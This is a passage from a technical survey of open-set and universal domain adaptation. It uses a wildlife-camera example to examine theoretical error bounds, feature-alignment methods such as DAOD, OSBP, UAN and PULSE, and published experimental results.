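An upper bound can also help in choosing what to minimise during training. Fang and colleagues used theirs to build an algorithm called Distribution Alignment with Open Difference (DAOD). It starts by guessing a label for every target photograph from the two nearest source photographs. If both show the same species, the target photograph gets that species as its label. If they show different species, it gets the label of the nearer one, provided that one is at most half as far away as the other. Otherwise it is labelled "unknown".

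The algorithm then repeats three steps ten times. First, it measures how far the source is from the target photographs it currently guesses are known, overall and class by class. Next, it finds the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of the source loss, these distances, the two halves of Δ and penalties that keep the classifier smooth. Finally, it uses the new classifier to replace the guessed labels.

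The discrepancy d is difficult to estimate because it is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, so DAOD replaces it with a kernel distance that compares the current classifier's average scores on the two sets of photographs. DAOD also trains with squared loss, which violates the triangle inequality that the theorem assumes. Fang and colleagues therefore proved a second bound for squared loss, which has square roots over the risks and uses a standard kernel distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, in place of d. The bound multiplies this distance by a large factor. With ten known classes and score functions whose norm and maximum are both limited to 1, the factor is 44, so a distance of 0.01 adds about 0.66 to the right-hand side through one of the square roots.

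The weights on Δ are also set by hand. If α is the weight on U_T and γ the weight on U_S, the theorem requires α = γ / (1 − π), so choosing α and γ implies a value for the novel share π. For the office objects, α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 imply π = 0.5, which fits a test with ten known classes and eleven unknown ones. For Office-Home and the face images, γ = 0.25 with the same α implies π = 0.375, although 40 of 65 classes were unknown in Office-Home and 48 of 68 in the face images. The theorem also gives U_S the same weight as the source risk, which would mean γ = 1, but the proof that DAOD's objective has a unique solution requires γ to be below 1.

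The quantity DAOD minimises is not an estimate of the bound, so a low value at the end of training does not guarantee a low target risk, although DAOD may still be a good algorithm.

### When a deep network drives Δ too low

Since R_unk cannot be negative, the proof also gives a lower limit, Δ ≥ −d. With d = 0.05, no classifier in the family has a true Δ below −0.05. Zhong, Fang and colleagues trained deep networks to minimise the estimated bound (*Bridging the Theoretical Bound and Deep Algorithms for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, 2020). They found that the estimate of Δ fell far below zero while target accuracy dropped.

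A network can lower Δ by labelling more target photographs and fewer source photographs "unknown". It is meant to do this by recognising new species, but a flexible network can also do it by learning to tell the two regions apart. If every photograph from the new region has dry scrub in the background, the network can label every photograph with scrub "unknown". Then U_T = 0, U_S = 1 and Δ = −1. The source risk may still be zero, but the network rejects all 800 known animals, so R_T = 0.8. Even without such a cue, a network that can memorise its training photographs can produce an estimate of −1 on them, and the true Δ then cannot be inferred from that estimate. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall below −1.

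The theorem still holds for the scrub detector. The detector disagrees with the all-"unknown" classifier on every source photograph and on no known animal in the target, so d for this family is 1. With R_S = 0, the bound on R_T / (1 − π) is 2 + Λ − 1 = 1 + Λ, and the true value is 1. The mistake is to minimise Δ on the assumption that d stays fixed.

Zhong and colleagues replace Δ with the ε-open-set difference:

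Δ_ε(h) = max{−ε, Δ(h)}

Once the estimate reaches −ε, the term is constant and has no gradient, so further rejections no longer lower it during training. The inequality still holds for any ε ≥ 0 because Δ_ε is never smaller than Δ. Zhong and colleagues also replace d with a narrower discrepancy that uses the network's class predictions as well as its internal features.

They set ε = 0 in their main comparisons, arguing that d should approach zero as training aligns the domains. With the correct π, the reward then stops when U_T = (1 − π) · U_S. In the running example, a network that names 98% of source photographs would stop gaining once it named 784 of the 1,000 target photographs. This condition fixes only how many photographs the network rejects, so a network that named all 200 new animals and only 584 of the known ones would also have Δ = 0. It would reject 27% of known animals in the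 target against 2% in the source, which is impossible if d is 0.05. The repaired term therefore depends on good alignment of the known classes but does not produce that alignment by itself.

Zhong and colleagues also tried other values of ε, which show roughly how low the estimate went. A floor of −0.2 had no effect when they moved from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures, so the estimate never fell that far. A floor of −0.4 also had no effect for the move from art to clip art, nor did one of −0.75 for faces in two different poses. The larger the gap between domains, the lower the estimate fell. The ecologists could therefore use a low estimate as a warning sign. If they knew π and found Δ = −0.3 on photographs kept out of training, they could infer from Δ ≥ −d that the discrepancy was about 0.3 or more, without labelling anything.

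The gain in accuracy was modest on the office objects, where the domains are fairly similar. Adding the original Δ to a baseline method raised the average OS from 88.0 to 89.9, and the version with a floor raised it to 91.0. With a further alignment step, the two versions scored 90.9 and 92.3.

However, these experiments do not use the correct π. Zhong and colleagues consider π impossible to evaluate accurately without more labels, so they replace 1 / (1 − π) with a hand-set number. They chose 1.25 for the office objects (a novel share of 20%), 1.1 for Office-Home and handwritten digits (9%), and 1.0 for faces (zero). A share of zero is plainly wrong for the face test, in which most of the people were unknown, so the network's ability to reject strangers there must depend a good deal on the other parts of its training objective.

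### Keeping the joint error in the objective

DAOD and the network of Zhong and colleagues both omit Λ from their objectives. This is reasonable when the input features are fixed, since Λ is then a constant, but a deep network changes its features during training. If it aligns the regions by mapping hyenas from the new region onto leopards from the old one, d may shrink while Λ grows, because no classifier that uses those features can label both correctly.

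In *Open-set Domain Adaptation via Joint Error based Multi-class Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2024), Zhang, Westfechtel and Harada proposed a bound that keeps the joint error in the objective. They handle the missing classes with positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which learns from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and others. Here the ten known species together serve as the labelled class, and the target photographs are the mixture.

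The bound refers to an imaginary "complete" source, S+, which is the old reserve with the new species added in the same proportion as in the target. Let f_S and f_T be classifiers that label the complete source and the target almost perfectly, and let D(a, b) be the rate at which two classifiers disagree. Then

R_T(h) ≤ R_S+(h) + D_T(f_S, f_T) + D_T(h, f_S) − |D_S+(f_S, f_T) − D_S+(h, f_T)| + θ

where θ collects the errors of f_S and f_T. If θ is zero, the proof takes two triangle inequalities. On the target, h disagrees with f_T at most as often as it disagrees with f_S plus as often as f_S disagrees with f_T. On the complete source, the risk of h is at least as large as the difference between the bars, so including both can only raise the right-hand side.

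Nobody can measure R_S+ directly, because the old reserve has no photographs of the new species. The PU estimate is

R_S+(h) = (1 − π) · [R_S(h) − U_S(h)] + U_T(h)

Dividing the PU estimate by 1 − π gives R_S + Δ, the sum in Fang and colleagues' theorem. Both methods count the target photographs that are given a name and subtract the number expected from the source. Fang and colleagues add d to allow for a mismatch between the known classes, whereas Zhang, Westfechtel and Harada assume that the feature extractor has removed it. For the classifier with the threshold, the PU estimate is 0.8 × (0.06 − 0.98) + 0.82 = 0.084. The true value is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.108. The estimate is too low by 0.024, which is again the 24 extra false rejections per 1,000 photographs.

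The assumption also requires the new species to look the same in the complete source as in the target. This part is easy to accept because the complete source is imaginary, so one can define its new species to match. The part about known species may not hold, because it depends on how training turns out.

R_S, U_S and U_T can be computed from the available data, but f_S and f_T cannot, so the algorithm trains two extra classifiers to stand in for them. Both must keep the estimated source risk low, and one must also make confident, consistent predictions on target photographs. The algorithm searches for the pair that makes the disagreement terms largest, then adjusts the features and the main classifier to reduce those terms. The result is an upper bound only if the search includes suitable versions of f_S and f_T, which cannot be checked without target labels.

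The algorithm estimates the share of known animals from its own predictions, starting from 100%. It also multiplies U_T by a factor β below 1 to stop the network from labelling every target photograph "unknown", a failure that the floor of Zhong and colleagues also prevents. The derivation gives β = 1, but the main experiments on Office-Home used 0.03. Raising β to 0.25 increased average unknown recall from 43.7% to 76.6% and lowered accuracy on known classes from 78.3% to 68.8%. The trade-off between the two kinds of error therefore depends largely on a factor that the bound does not include.

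### No target data, and source classes that disappear

Sometimes the classifier has to be finished before anyone has a photograph from the new region. If the ecologists have labelled data from several reserves, this is domain generalisation, and Wang and colleagues give an open-set bound for it. In the present notation, with R_i for the risk in the i-th reserve,

R_T(h) ≤ Σ w_i · R_i(h) + (γ + ρ)/2 + λ + π · R_unk(h)

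The weights w_i describe the mixture of reserves that comes closest to the target, and γ (unrelated to DAOD's weight) is the distance between that mixture and the target. ρ is the largest distance between any two mixtures of reserves, and λ is the joint error between the target and the closest mixture. The last term multiplies the novel share by the rate at which the classifier accepts unseen classes as known. It is 0.2 for the classifier that never rejects and 0.06 for the one with the threshold. In each case, this equals the new animals' contribution to R_T.

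That exactness has a drawback, because the last term restates the error on unseen classes and gives no way to estimate it. Before deployment the ecologists can compute the risks R_i and the distance ρ, but everything else in the bound depends on the target. The distance γ is also measured between the reserves and all target inputs, including the new species, so the bound may count the same animals twice. Since R_T is at most R_known + π · R_unk, it would be enough to compare the reserves with known target animals only.

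Wang and colleagues have no real unknown animals to train on, so they use an image generator to make artificial ones that resemble the known classes but differ in some details. They argue that training on these lowers R_unk. This works to the extent that real new species resemble the artificial ones, and the bound does not address how closely they do. The choice of artificial examples mattered in their tests on Office-Home, where the same method had an H-score of 91.1 with images from an older generator and 99.0 with their own.

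The opposite problem occurs when some source classes are missing from the target. Suppose two of the ten species do not live in the new region and make up 15% of the source photographs. Two classifiers that differ only on those species disagree on 15% of the source and on nothing in the target, so d is at least 0.15 and adds at least 0.30 to the bound of Fang and colleagues, even if the other eight species look the same in both regions. Universal domain adaptation therefore needs a different bound. *Unveiling Class-Labeling Structure for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an early one, which covers only the risk on classes that the two domains share. It assumes that all classes are about equally common and does not limit how often a classifier gives a new species a known name.

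*Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) starts from the theorem of Fang and colleagues, but describes Λ as a regularisation term that keeps similar samples close together. DAOD has such a term, but it is separate from Λ. An algorithm can compute and reduce a regularisation term, but it cannot compute Λ, which depends on unavailable labels.

The paper then proves its own bound for the universal case. It replaces d with the chi-square divergence, which compares how inputs and labels occur together in the shared classes and so requires target labels. The right-hand side also includes the target loss on unseen classes, multiplied by an adjustable weight. That weight is 1 in all the experiments, so the term cancels with the same loss in R_T on the left, leaving a statement about known classes. Two constants, A and B, must be large enough for intermediate inequalities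 to hold, but the bound does not determine their size.

The method fills in the missing target labels with guesses from a support vector machine, which labels an input "unknown" when its highest score falls below a threshold. In each of up to 20 rounds, it uses a larger share of the inputs guessed to be known, then revises the guesses. The threshold ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the six datasets, and neither the theorem of Fang and colleagues nor the new one gives a rule for choosing it.

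## Why matching the two domains can hide unseen classes

Target risk depends partly on the discrepancy between the domains, which many adaptation methods try to reduce by changing the features. A deep network has a feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns those features into a label. Domain alignment trains the extractor until the features have the same distribution in the source and the target. Adversarial alignment does this by training a second classifier to predict which region a photograph came from, while training the extractor to make that prediction fail. Other methods directly reduce a distance, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), between the source and target features.

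When both regions have the same species, alignment can remove differences in light and vegetation that are unrelated to species. But if the target also has new species, matching the regions completely gives those species the features of known species in the source. This can cause negative transfer, where the adapted model does worse on the target than a model without adaptation.

### A ceiling on unknown recall

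Suppose the match is perfect. The classifier receives only the features, so it must answer "unknown" equally often in both regions. Let ε be its false-rejection rate on the source, r its unknown recall and f its false-rejection rate on known target animals. Then

π · r + (1 − π) · f = ε

Since f cannot be negative, r ≤ ε/π. The missed new animals add π · (1 − r) to the target risk, so R_T ≥ π − ε.

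If the ecologists' classifier rejects 2% of source photographs, it also rejects 2% of target photographs after alignment, or 20 of every 1,000. Even if all 20 show new species, unknown recall is only 10%, because 200 of the 1,000 photographs show new species. The classifier labels the other 180 as known species, so its error is at least 18%, however well it does on the ten known species.

Rejecting more photographs doesn't avoid this, because every rejected source photograph is an error. R_S is therefore at least ε, and R_S + R_T is at least π. To recognise 70% of the new animals, the classifier would have to reject at least 14% of source photographs.

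An imperfect match raises the upper limit on recall. If the rate of "unknown" answers can be up to δ higher in the target than in the source, then r ≤ (ε + δ)/π. With ε held at 2%, a δ of 0.05 allows recall of up to 35%, and a recall of 70% needs a δ of at least 0.12. The classifier can therefore flag more new species only to the extent that alignment has failed.

There is a more general theorem of this kind. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proved it for two classes, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number. Let J_Y be the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the label distributions of the two domains, and J_Z the same divergence between their feature distributions. If J_Z is no larger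 than J_Y,

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (√J_Y − √J_Z)²

Better alignment makes J_Z smaller and so raises the minimum combined error. Unseen classes are an extreme case, since the label u has probability zero in the source and π in the target. With perfect alignment and the known species in unchanged proportions, the theorem gives a minimum of about 0.05 in the running example, while counting rejections gives 0.2. The 2019 paper shows that separate extractors for the two regions do not help, because the argument depends only on the features that reach the classifier.

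Alignment can also reduce accuracy on known species. Suppose hyenas make up 30% of source photographs, so alignment requires 300 of the 1,000 target photographs to have hyena features. If the target photographs include 240 hyenas and 200 animals from new species that all look most like hyenas, 440 photographs resemble hyenas. The extractor must give 140 of them the features of other species, and any hyenas among those 140 will probably be misclassified.

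### Matching only the known classes

If the extractor matches the source with only the known part of the target, leaving out the new species, the classifier rejects 2% of known animals in both regions, but the match doesn't constrain how often it rejects new ones. "Unknown" therefore no longer has to be equally common in the two regions. Of 1,000 target photographs, the classifier may reject anywhere from 16, if it misses every new animal, to 216, if it finds them all. This match removes the ceiling, but it doesn't teach the classifier to recognise anything new.

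The ecologists don't know which target photographs to leave out. When only the proportions of shared classes differ, Tachet des Combes and colleagues can correct the mismatch without target labels. They weight each source class by the ratio of its target share to its source share, then match the target with this reweighted source. If leopards are half as common in the new region, each source photograph of a leopard gets a weight of one half. The method estimates the ratios from the classifier's pattern of mistakes on the source and the labels it predicts on the target.

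For the unknown label, the ratio would be π divided by zero, which violates their method's assumption that every class has some probability in the source. Reweighting photographs from the old reserve cannot represent an animal that never appears in them, so an open-set method has to treat some target photographs differently.

### Open-set backpropagation (OSBP)

The method of Saito and colleagues, usually called OSBP, doesn't decide beforehand which photographs are new. Its classifier has C + 1 outputs, and both the classifier and the extractor first learn to name the labelled source photographs correctly. For target photographs, let p be the probability that the classifier gives to "unknown". The method adds the loss

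L = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p), with t = 0.5

The classifier minimises L, which pulls p towards 0.5 for every target photograph and so creates a provisional boundary between known and unknown. The extractor maximises the same loss. L is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at 0.1 or 0.9, so the extractor can raise L by moving p in either direction. It can make the features more like those of a known species, which lowers p, or less like them, which raises p. The two parts train together, with a layer that reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the extractor.

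The slope of L is (p − t) / (p · (1 − p)), so the extractor pushes each photograph's p further from t. Source training keeps p low for anything that resembles a source photograph, so known species tend to start below t and unfamiliar ones above it. But the loss depends on resemblance, not species. A leopard in dry scrub may end up as "unknown", and a wolf that looks like a domestic dog may end up as a dog. In one of Saito and colleagues' tests, the classifier labelled some pictures of unseen classes "motorcycle". They suggest this happened because those pictures, like many motorcycle pictures, contained people.

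At t = 1 the extractor can only lower p, which is ordinary alignment of the whole target domain. If that alignment succeeds, the ceiling applies. When Saito and colleagues raised t in a test on office objects, the classifier labelled more target pictures "unknown" and overall accuracy fell. A perfect match would have led to few "unknown" labels, so the extractor probably never achieved one.

In the OSBP paper's experiments on handwritten and printed digits, full alignment made unseen classes harder to detect, as expected. The digits 0 to 4 were known and 5 to 9 unseen, and every method except OSBP used an open-set support vector machine for its final decisions. Without alignment, the support vector machine averaged 57.7% accuracy on known digits and 65.7% unknown recall. Adversarial alignment raised accuracy on known digits to 69.4% but cut unknown recall to 15.3%. OSBP reached 81.7% accuracy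 on known digits and 85.9% unknown recall.

On the office objects, alignment instead caused the support vector machine to reject more known objects when it used features from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The ceiling does not predict this error. Accuracy on known objects fell from 37.1% without alignment to 28.5% with MMD and 22.7% with adversarial alignment, while unknown recall, calculated from the task-level OS and OS* scores, rose from about 88% to more than 94%. With features from the later VGG network, neither kind of alignment did any harm, and accuracy on known objects rose by about one percentage point.

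OSBP can also draw a poor boundary even when it has learned useful features. In a test on house numbers with no change of domain, OSBP's "unknown" output detected 19.2% of unseen digits, while a support vector machine using the same features detected 93.1%. *SoDa2* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying land cover in hyperspectral images (images with many wavelength bands), also reports that OSBP is relatively weak at identifying unknown classes.

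### Weighting and separating before alignment

Another approach estimates which target photographs show known species and aligns mainly those. The universal adaptation network (UAN) of You and colleagues gives each target photograph x the weight

w(x) = s(x) − H(x) / log C

Here s(x) is the estimated probability that the photograph came from the source. H(x) is the entropy of the predicted species, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many species. A photograph gets a high weight if it looks like a source photograph and the classifier assigns it a species with high confidence. The weight multiplies the photograph's contribution to adversarial alignment. If every known animal had a weight of 1 and every new one had a weight of 0, the target side of the problem would be the same as in closed-set alignment.

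UAN also weights source photographs, in case some source classes are missing from the target. Yin and colleagues found that these weights did not separate shared classes from missing ones well. Source training makes the classifier confident about every source photograph, so the entropy of its predictions does little to distinguish the two groups. Yin and colleagues instead weight each source class by the margin between the two highest probabilities, averaged over the target photographs assigned to that class. They weight each target photograph by its highest probability.

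Separation methods divide known from unknown inputs more explicitly. According to *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Separate to Adapt first uses a set of binary classifiers to score how similar each target input is to each source class. It then trains a second classifier to make a finer division, using the most similar inputs as examples of "known" and the least similar as examples of "unknown".

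These methods need to identify the new species before they can align the right photographs, but they need aligned features to identify new species reliably. A wolf that looks slightly like a dog gets a high weight, and alignment then makes its features more dog-like, which raises its weight further. A leopard in dry scrub may get a low weight and be left out, although alignment was supposed to help with such photographs.

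The first guess limits how many new animals the ecologists' threshold classifier can find after alignment. In the target, it gives known labels to 760 photographs of known animals and 60 of new ones. If the ecologists align those 820 photographs perfectly with the source, the classifier will reject 2% of them, or about 16. Even if all 16 show new animals, adding them to the 140 it had already rejected gives only 156 of the 200, or 78%. At least 44 new animals stay hidden, and better alignment of the same 820 photographs won't reveal them.

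According to *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, work on a method called ThDAN found that many unknown inputs enter the alignment early in training, when known and unknown inputs have similar weights. Later training may not undo the damage. ThDAN therefore adjusts its threshold during training and gradually adds inputs that look known. This reduces early mistakes, but it still depends on the classifier being most confident about the right inputs.

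### The DAOD experiments of 2020

Fang and colleagues tested DAOD, the algorithm motivated by their bound, on 38 adaptation tasks: six with office objects (Office-31), twelve from Office-Home and twenty with faces photographed in five poses (PIE). OSNN, the baseline without transfer, used the nearest-neighbour rule that also produces DAOD's initial labels. Transfer Component Analysis (TCA), a closed-set method, aligned all target inputs with the source before the same rule labelled them. Mean OS was 50.6 for OSNN, 37.5 for TCA and 69.3 for DAOD.

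Fang and colleagues interpret the drop from 50.6 to 37.5 as negative transfer. Each cell below gives average accuracy on known classes, then approximate unknown recall calculated from OS and OS*, both in percent.

| Dataset | No transfer (OSNN) | Full alignment (TCA) | DAOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 74 / 37 | 69 / 53 | 86 / 81 |
| Office-Home | 44 / 69 | 41 / 37 | 70 / 50 |
| PIE faces | 46 / 79 | 26 / 27 | 66 / 33 |

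Full alignment hid unseen classes on Office-Home and the faces, but not on Office-31, where unknown recall rose. Most of the drop in mean OS comes from the faces, where known accuracy also fell by 20 points. The experiment did not include the face tasks without strangers, so some of that loss may come from TCA working poorly on these faces in general.

DAOD has a large lead in OS, but on the faces it recognised only about a third of the people from unseen classes as unknown. OSNN, which uses no transfer, recognised almost four fifths. OSNN also has the higher harmonic mean of the averages in the table, about 59 against 44 for DAOD. On the two object datasets, DAOD is ahead in both OS and the harmonic mean.

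The published scores for OSBP are less reliable. For the move from the good camera to the webcam, an OS* of 94.6 and an OS of 98.9 imply an unknown recall of 142%. One pair of face poses implies 214%, and two others imply less than zero. These entries must contain errors, so the reported 3.4-point lead of DAOD over OSBP is weak evidence that DAOD is better.

Experiments support aligning the part of the target that looks known. When Fang and colleagues removed the alignment term from DAOD, accuracy fell below the best competing method on all three datasets. They also varied the threshold used for the first guesses from 0 to 0.9, and the results changed little, apparently because later rounds corrected many of the guesses. The circular problem may therefore be less severe in practice than in the worst case, at least when the features already separate the classes fairly well.

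### Recent comparisons

Newer experiments show that alignment can still do harm, but the largest losses occur when many source classes are missing from the target. Fang, Lu and Lin (2024), a different group from the one behind DAOD, tested universal adaptation under this condition in *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation*, presented in 2025. Their Office-Home setup had 50 classes only in the source, 10 in both domains and 5 only in the target. When moving from product pictures to real-world photographs, a model trained only on the source had an H-score of 63.2, compared with 27.3 for UAN.

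They then measured how accurate the weights need to be. Using the true classes, they made a controlled fraction of the weights wrong, counting a weight as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 0.5. When three quarters of all classes appeared only in the source, weighted alignment needed fewer than about 20% of its weights to be wrong to beat source-only training, but real methods got more than half of them wrong. When a quarter of the classes appeared only in the source, alignment tolerated an error rate of about 35%, and real methods had an error rate close to 30%.

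Fang, Lu and Lin trace the problem to dimensional collapse, in which target features lose much of their variety because labelled source data dominate training. They added a loss on unlabelled target images that keeps the features of two altered copies of an image close together and spreads the features of different images apart. With this loss, UAN's score rose from 27.3 to 71.8. This suggests that better features can help more than a better weighting formula. The ecologists' problem is milder, however, if all ten known species live in the new region.

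Deng and Jia (2023) ran tests closer to that case in *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models*, using DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. They kept its feature extractor fixed and trained only the classifier on top. The table gives H-scores for the tasks where the target contained every source class plus unseen classes.

| Dataset (known classes) | Source only | DANCE | UniOT |
|---|---|---|---|
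| Office-31 (10) | 92.3 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Office-Home (15) | 81.8 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| VisDA (6) | 64.5 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| DomainNet (150) | 70.4 | 70.5 | 72.6 |

DANCE clusters the target features and either draws them towards the source or treats them as unknown. UniOT matches only the target inputs it can pair confidently with source classes. Neither did worse than source-only training on these tasks. But in a test on Office-31 where the target had no unseen classes and lacked 21 of the source classes, UniOT scored 41.0 and the source-only model scored 90.5. Deng and Jia conclude that, across all their settings, existing methods generally fail to improve on source-only training when the features are this good.

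A fixed extractor also makes the damage described above less likely, since training cannot move wolves onto dogs inside the pretrained features. Deng and Jia kept the extractor fixed because training all of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, on VisDA's source data gave a source-only H-score of 2.2, compared with 70.3 for the fixed version. None of these tests aligned the entire target using a modern extractor, so they do not show how much harm that would do when unseen classes are the only mismatch.

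One alternative is to avoid matching image features altogether. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that generates text from images to propose names for the objects in target pictures. The method removes names that duplicate source classes, and CLIP then classifies each picture using the source names and the remaining new ones. The method raised the H-score by 7.9% on average over earlier methods, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping feature matching, because the method also gains information from the generated names. Those names can also cause errors. In one example, the model called a computer monitor "Panasonic", which would have counted as a new class without filtering.

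## When unlabelled target data reveal the new class

The bound on target error requires the novel share π, and the weighting methods need a first guess at which photographs show new species. The ecologists can collect as many unlabelled photographs as they like, but even unlimited data from both regions may fit several values of π equally well unless the ecologists make some assumption about how the animals look.

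### Many novel shares for the same photographs

Take a single known species, fallow deer, and sort the photographs by coat. In the old reserve, half the deer have spotted coats, half have dark coats and none have stripes. In the new region, 40% of all the animals are spotted, 30% are dark and 30% are striped. If deer look the same in both regions, a novel share of 0.4 fits these figures exactly, and so does a share of 0.6:

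0.6 · (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.4 · (0.25, 0, 0.75) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)

0.4 · (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.6 · (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)

Every share from 0.4 to 1 fits the three percentages, and more photographs would only make those percentages more precise. A share below 0.4 is impossible because deer would then make up more than 60% of the animals, and dark deer alone more than 30%.

The ambiguity also affects the classifier. One that labels spotted and dark animals "deer" and striped ones "unknown" has an error of 0.1 if π is 0.4, 0.3 if π is 0.6, and 0.5 if π is 0.8. In the last case, the ecologists would do better to label everything "unknown", with an error of 0.2. They cannot tell from the photographs alone which value of π is correct.

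If we also assume that at least one kind of photograph shows only deer, the share of new species must be 0.4. Suppose no new species has a dark coat. Then the 30% of animals with dark coats are all deer, and since half of all deer are dark, deer make up 60% of the animals. The ecologists don't need to know which coat only deer have. For each coat found in the old reserve, they divide its frequency in the new region by its frequency among deer, which gives 0.8 for spotted and 0.6 for dark. The smallest ratio, 0.6, is the share of deer.

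This ratio is never smaller than the true share of deer, so if the assumption is wrong, the method underestimates π. That can make the bound on target error too low.

With one known class, the task is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The old deer photographs are the labelled positives, and the photographs from the new region are the unlabelled mixture.

### Ten known species in new proportions

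With ten known species, the proportions among them can also change. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies open-set label shift, which is label shift with a new class added. In this setting, leopards may become rarer, but a photograph of a leopard must be as likely to show dry scrub as before.

Under this assumption, finding the class proportions is enough to derive the best classifier. Subtracting each known class from the target distribution, in its estimated proportion, leaves the distribution of the new class, and Bayes' rule then gives the classifier. Garg and colleagues give three conditions that bear on when the data determine the proportions.

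Weak positivity requires a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which no known class looks like a weighted combination of the others. If the ecologists knew this set, they could solve for the ten proportions from the frequencies within it. When every class occurs in the target, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the ecologists don't know which inputs belong to the set. Garg and colleagues give an example with two known classes and five kinds of input, where two different solutions satisfy weak positivity, each on a different pair of inputs. One solution gives the known classes 30% each and the new class 40%. The other gives the known classes 19% and 50%, and the new class 31%.

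Strong positivity requires every known class to have some inputs that no other class, known or new, produces. The ecologists would need some photographs of each species, perhaps clear side views in daylight, that could not show anything else. With these, the smallest-ratio calculation works for each species in turn, though blurred night pictures can remain ambiguous.

Separability requires that new species never look like anything in the source. Known species may resemble each other, as long as none looks like a blend of the rest. Either strong positivity or separability is enough to determine π, but neither is necessary, since Garg and colleagues give an example that satisfies neither and still has only one solution. They find it by trying every candidate set, but the number of sets grows exponentially, so the search is impractical for photographs.

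### Why ten separate estimates go wrong

Strong positivity suggests a simple way to estimate π. One can treat leopards as the positive class and everything else in the target as negative, estimate the share of leopards, and repeat this for the other nine species. Subtracting the ten shares from 1 gives π.

However, PU estimates tend to be too high, and their errors add up in the subtraction. Suppose each of the ten species makes up 8% of the animals but is estimated at 9.5%. The estimates then sum to 95%, which leaves a novel share of 5% instead of 20%.

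Combining the ten classifiers also causes errors on known classes. The method labels an animal "unknown" if all ten classifiers reject it, so a leopard becomes "unknown" whenever the leopard classifier misses it and no other classifier accepts it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Garg and colleagues found that this method recognised 99.1% of the new inputs but had an accuracy of only 22.6% on known classes.

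### PULSE

Their own method, PULSE, reduces the ten PU problems to one. It first trains an ordinary ten-class classifier on the source, then uses its scores to estimate each species' share of the target.

To estimate the share of leopards, PULSE uses a score threshold above which almost every photograph shows a leopard. Suppose 40% of held-out leopard photographs from the old reserve score above 0.95, and 3.8% of the photographs from the new region do. The estimated share of leopards is 3.8/40, or 9.5%. The true share is 8%, so leopards account for 3.2 of the 3.8 percentage points and other animals account for the rest. A higher threshold would include fewer other animals but leave fewer photographs to count. PULSE picks the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit on the ratio.

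PULSE uses these ten estimates only to find the proportions among known species, and doesn't subtract them from 1. If all ten are 9.5%, dividing each by their sum gives the correct 10%, because an error common to all species cancels out.

Next, PULSE resamples the source photographs in those proportions. The resampled source now has the same distribution as the known part of the target, which leaves a single PU problem with all known species together as the positive class. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the resampled source from the target. Applying the ratio calculation to its scores gives an estimate of π.

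A large discriminator network can memorise which photographs came from the new region and so treat the leopards there as new. To prevent this, PULSE ranks the target photographs by how much they resemble the source. If the current estimate of π is 0.2, it sets aside the 800 of every 1,000 that most resemble the source and trains on the other 200 as examples of "new", then estimates π again and repeats. The final classifier takes the probability of "unknown" from the discriminator and divides the rest among the ten species, using the source classifier's scores corrected for the new proportions.

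Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy on all target inputs, in percent, followed by the absolute error in the estimate of π. OSBP, the method of Saito and colleagues, does not estimate π, so the fraction of inputs it labels "unknown" serves as the estimate.

| Dataset | Source only | OSBP | Discriminator alone | Separate PU problems | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
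| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 67.1 / – | 63.1 / 0.16 | 47.4 / 0.33 | 83.6 / 0.04 | 86.1 / 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 46.6 / – | 36.1 / 0.41 | 45.8 / 0.05 | 36.3 / 0.30 | 63.4 / 0.08 |
| Newsgroups (text) | 39.3 / – | 43.4 / 0.16 | 50.9 / 0.18 | 52.1 / 0.37 | 62.2 / 0.06 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 41.4 / – | 43.8 / 0.21 | 40.6 / 0.08 | 46.0 / 0.31 | 48.9 / 0.04 |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets and the best estimate of π on six. On CIFAR-100 the plain discriminator estimated π more closely, although its accuracy was much lower.

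The design of these tests favours PULSE. Garg and colleagues made each source and target by randomly splitting one dataset, so the known classes looked the same in both. They also ran the competing adaptation methods with default settings, and found that removing the loss terms that align the domains or changing the rejection threshold improved those methods. The new class also made up a large share of the target data, from 0.22 to 0.64.

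The error in the estimated proportions is also guaranteed to shrink with the square root of the number of examples, provided every class has a score above which all inputs truly belong to it. When source examples are the scarce ones, this error grows faster than the number of classes. The guarantee does not cover a class without such a score, and Garg and colleagues say PULSE can fail in that case.

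### A guarantee on unknown recall

Sometimes the ecologists care less about knowing π exactly than about not missing new species. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) show how to set a threshold that achieves a chosen unknown recall with high probability, given an upper limit on π. The method requires the known classes to have the same distribution in both samples.

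The calculation is the same kind of subtraction as in the open-set difference. Suppose known species haven't changed, π is 0.2, and the classifier flags 2% of source photographs and 15.6% of target photographs as new. Then

unknown recall = (0.156 − 0.8 · 0.02) / 0.2 = 0.70

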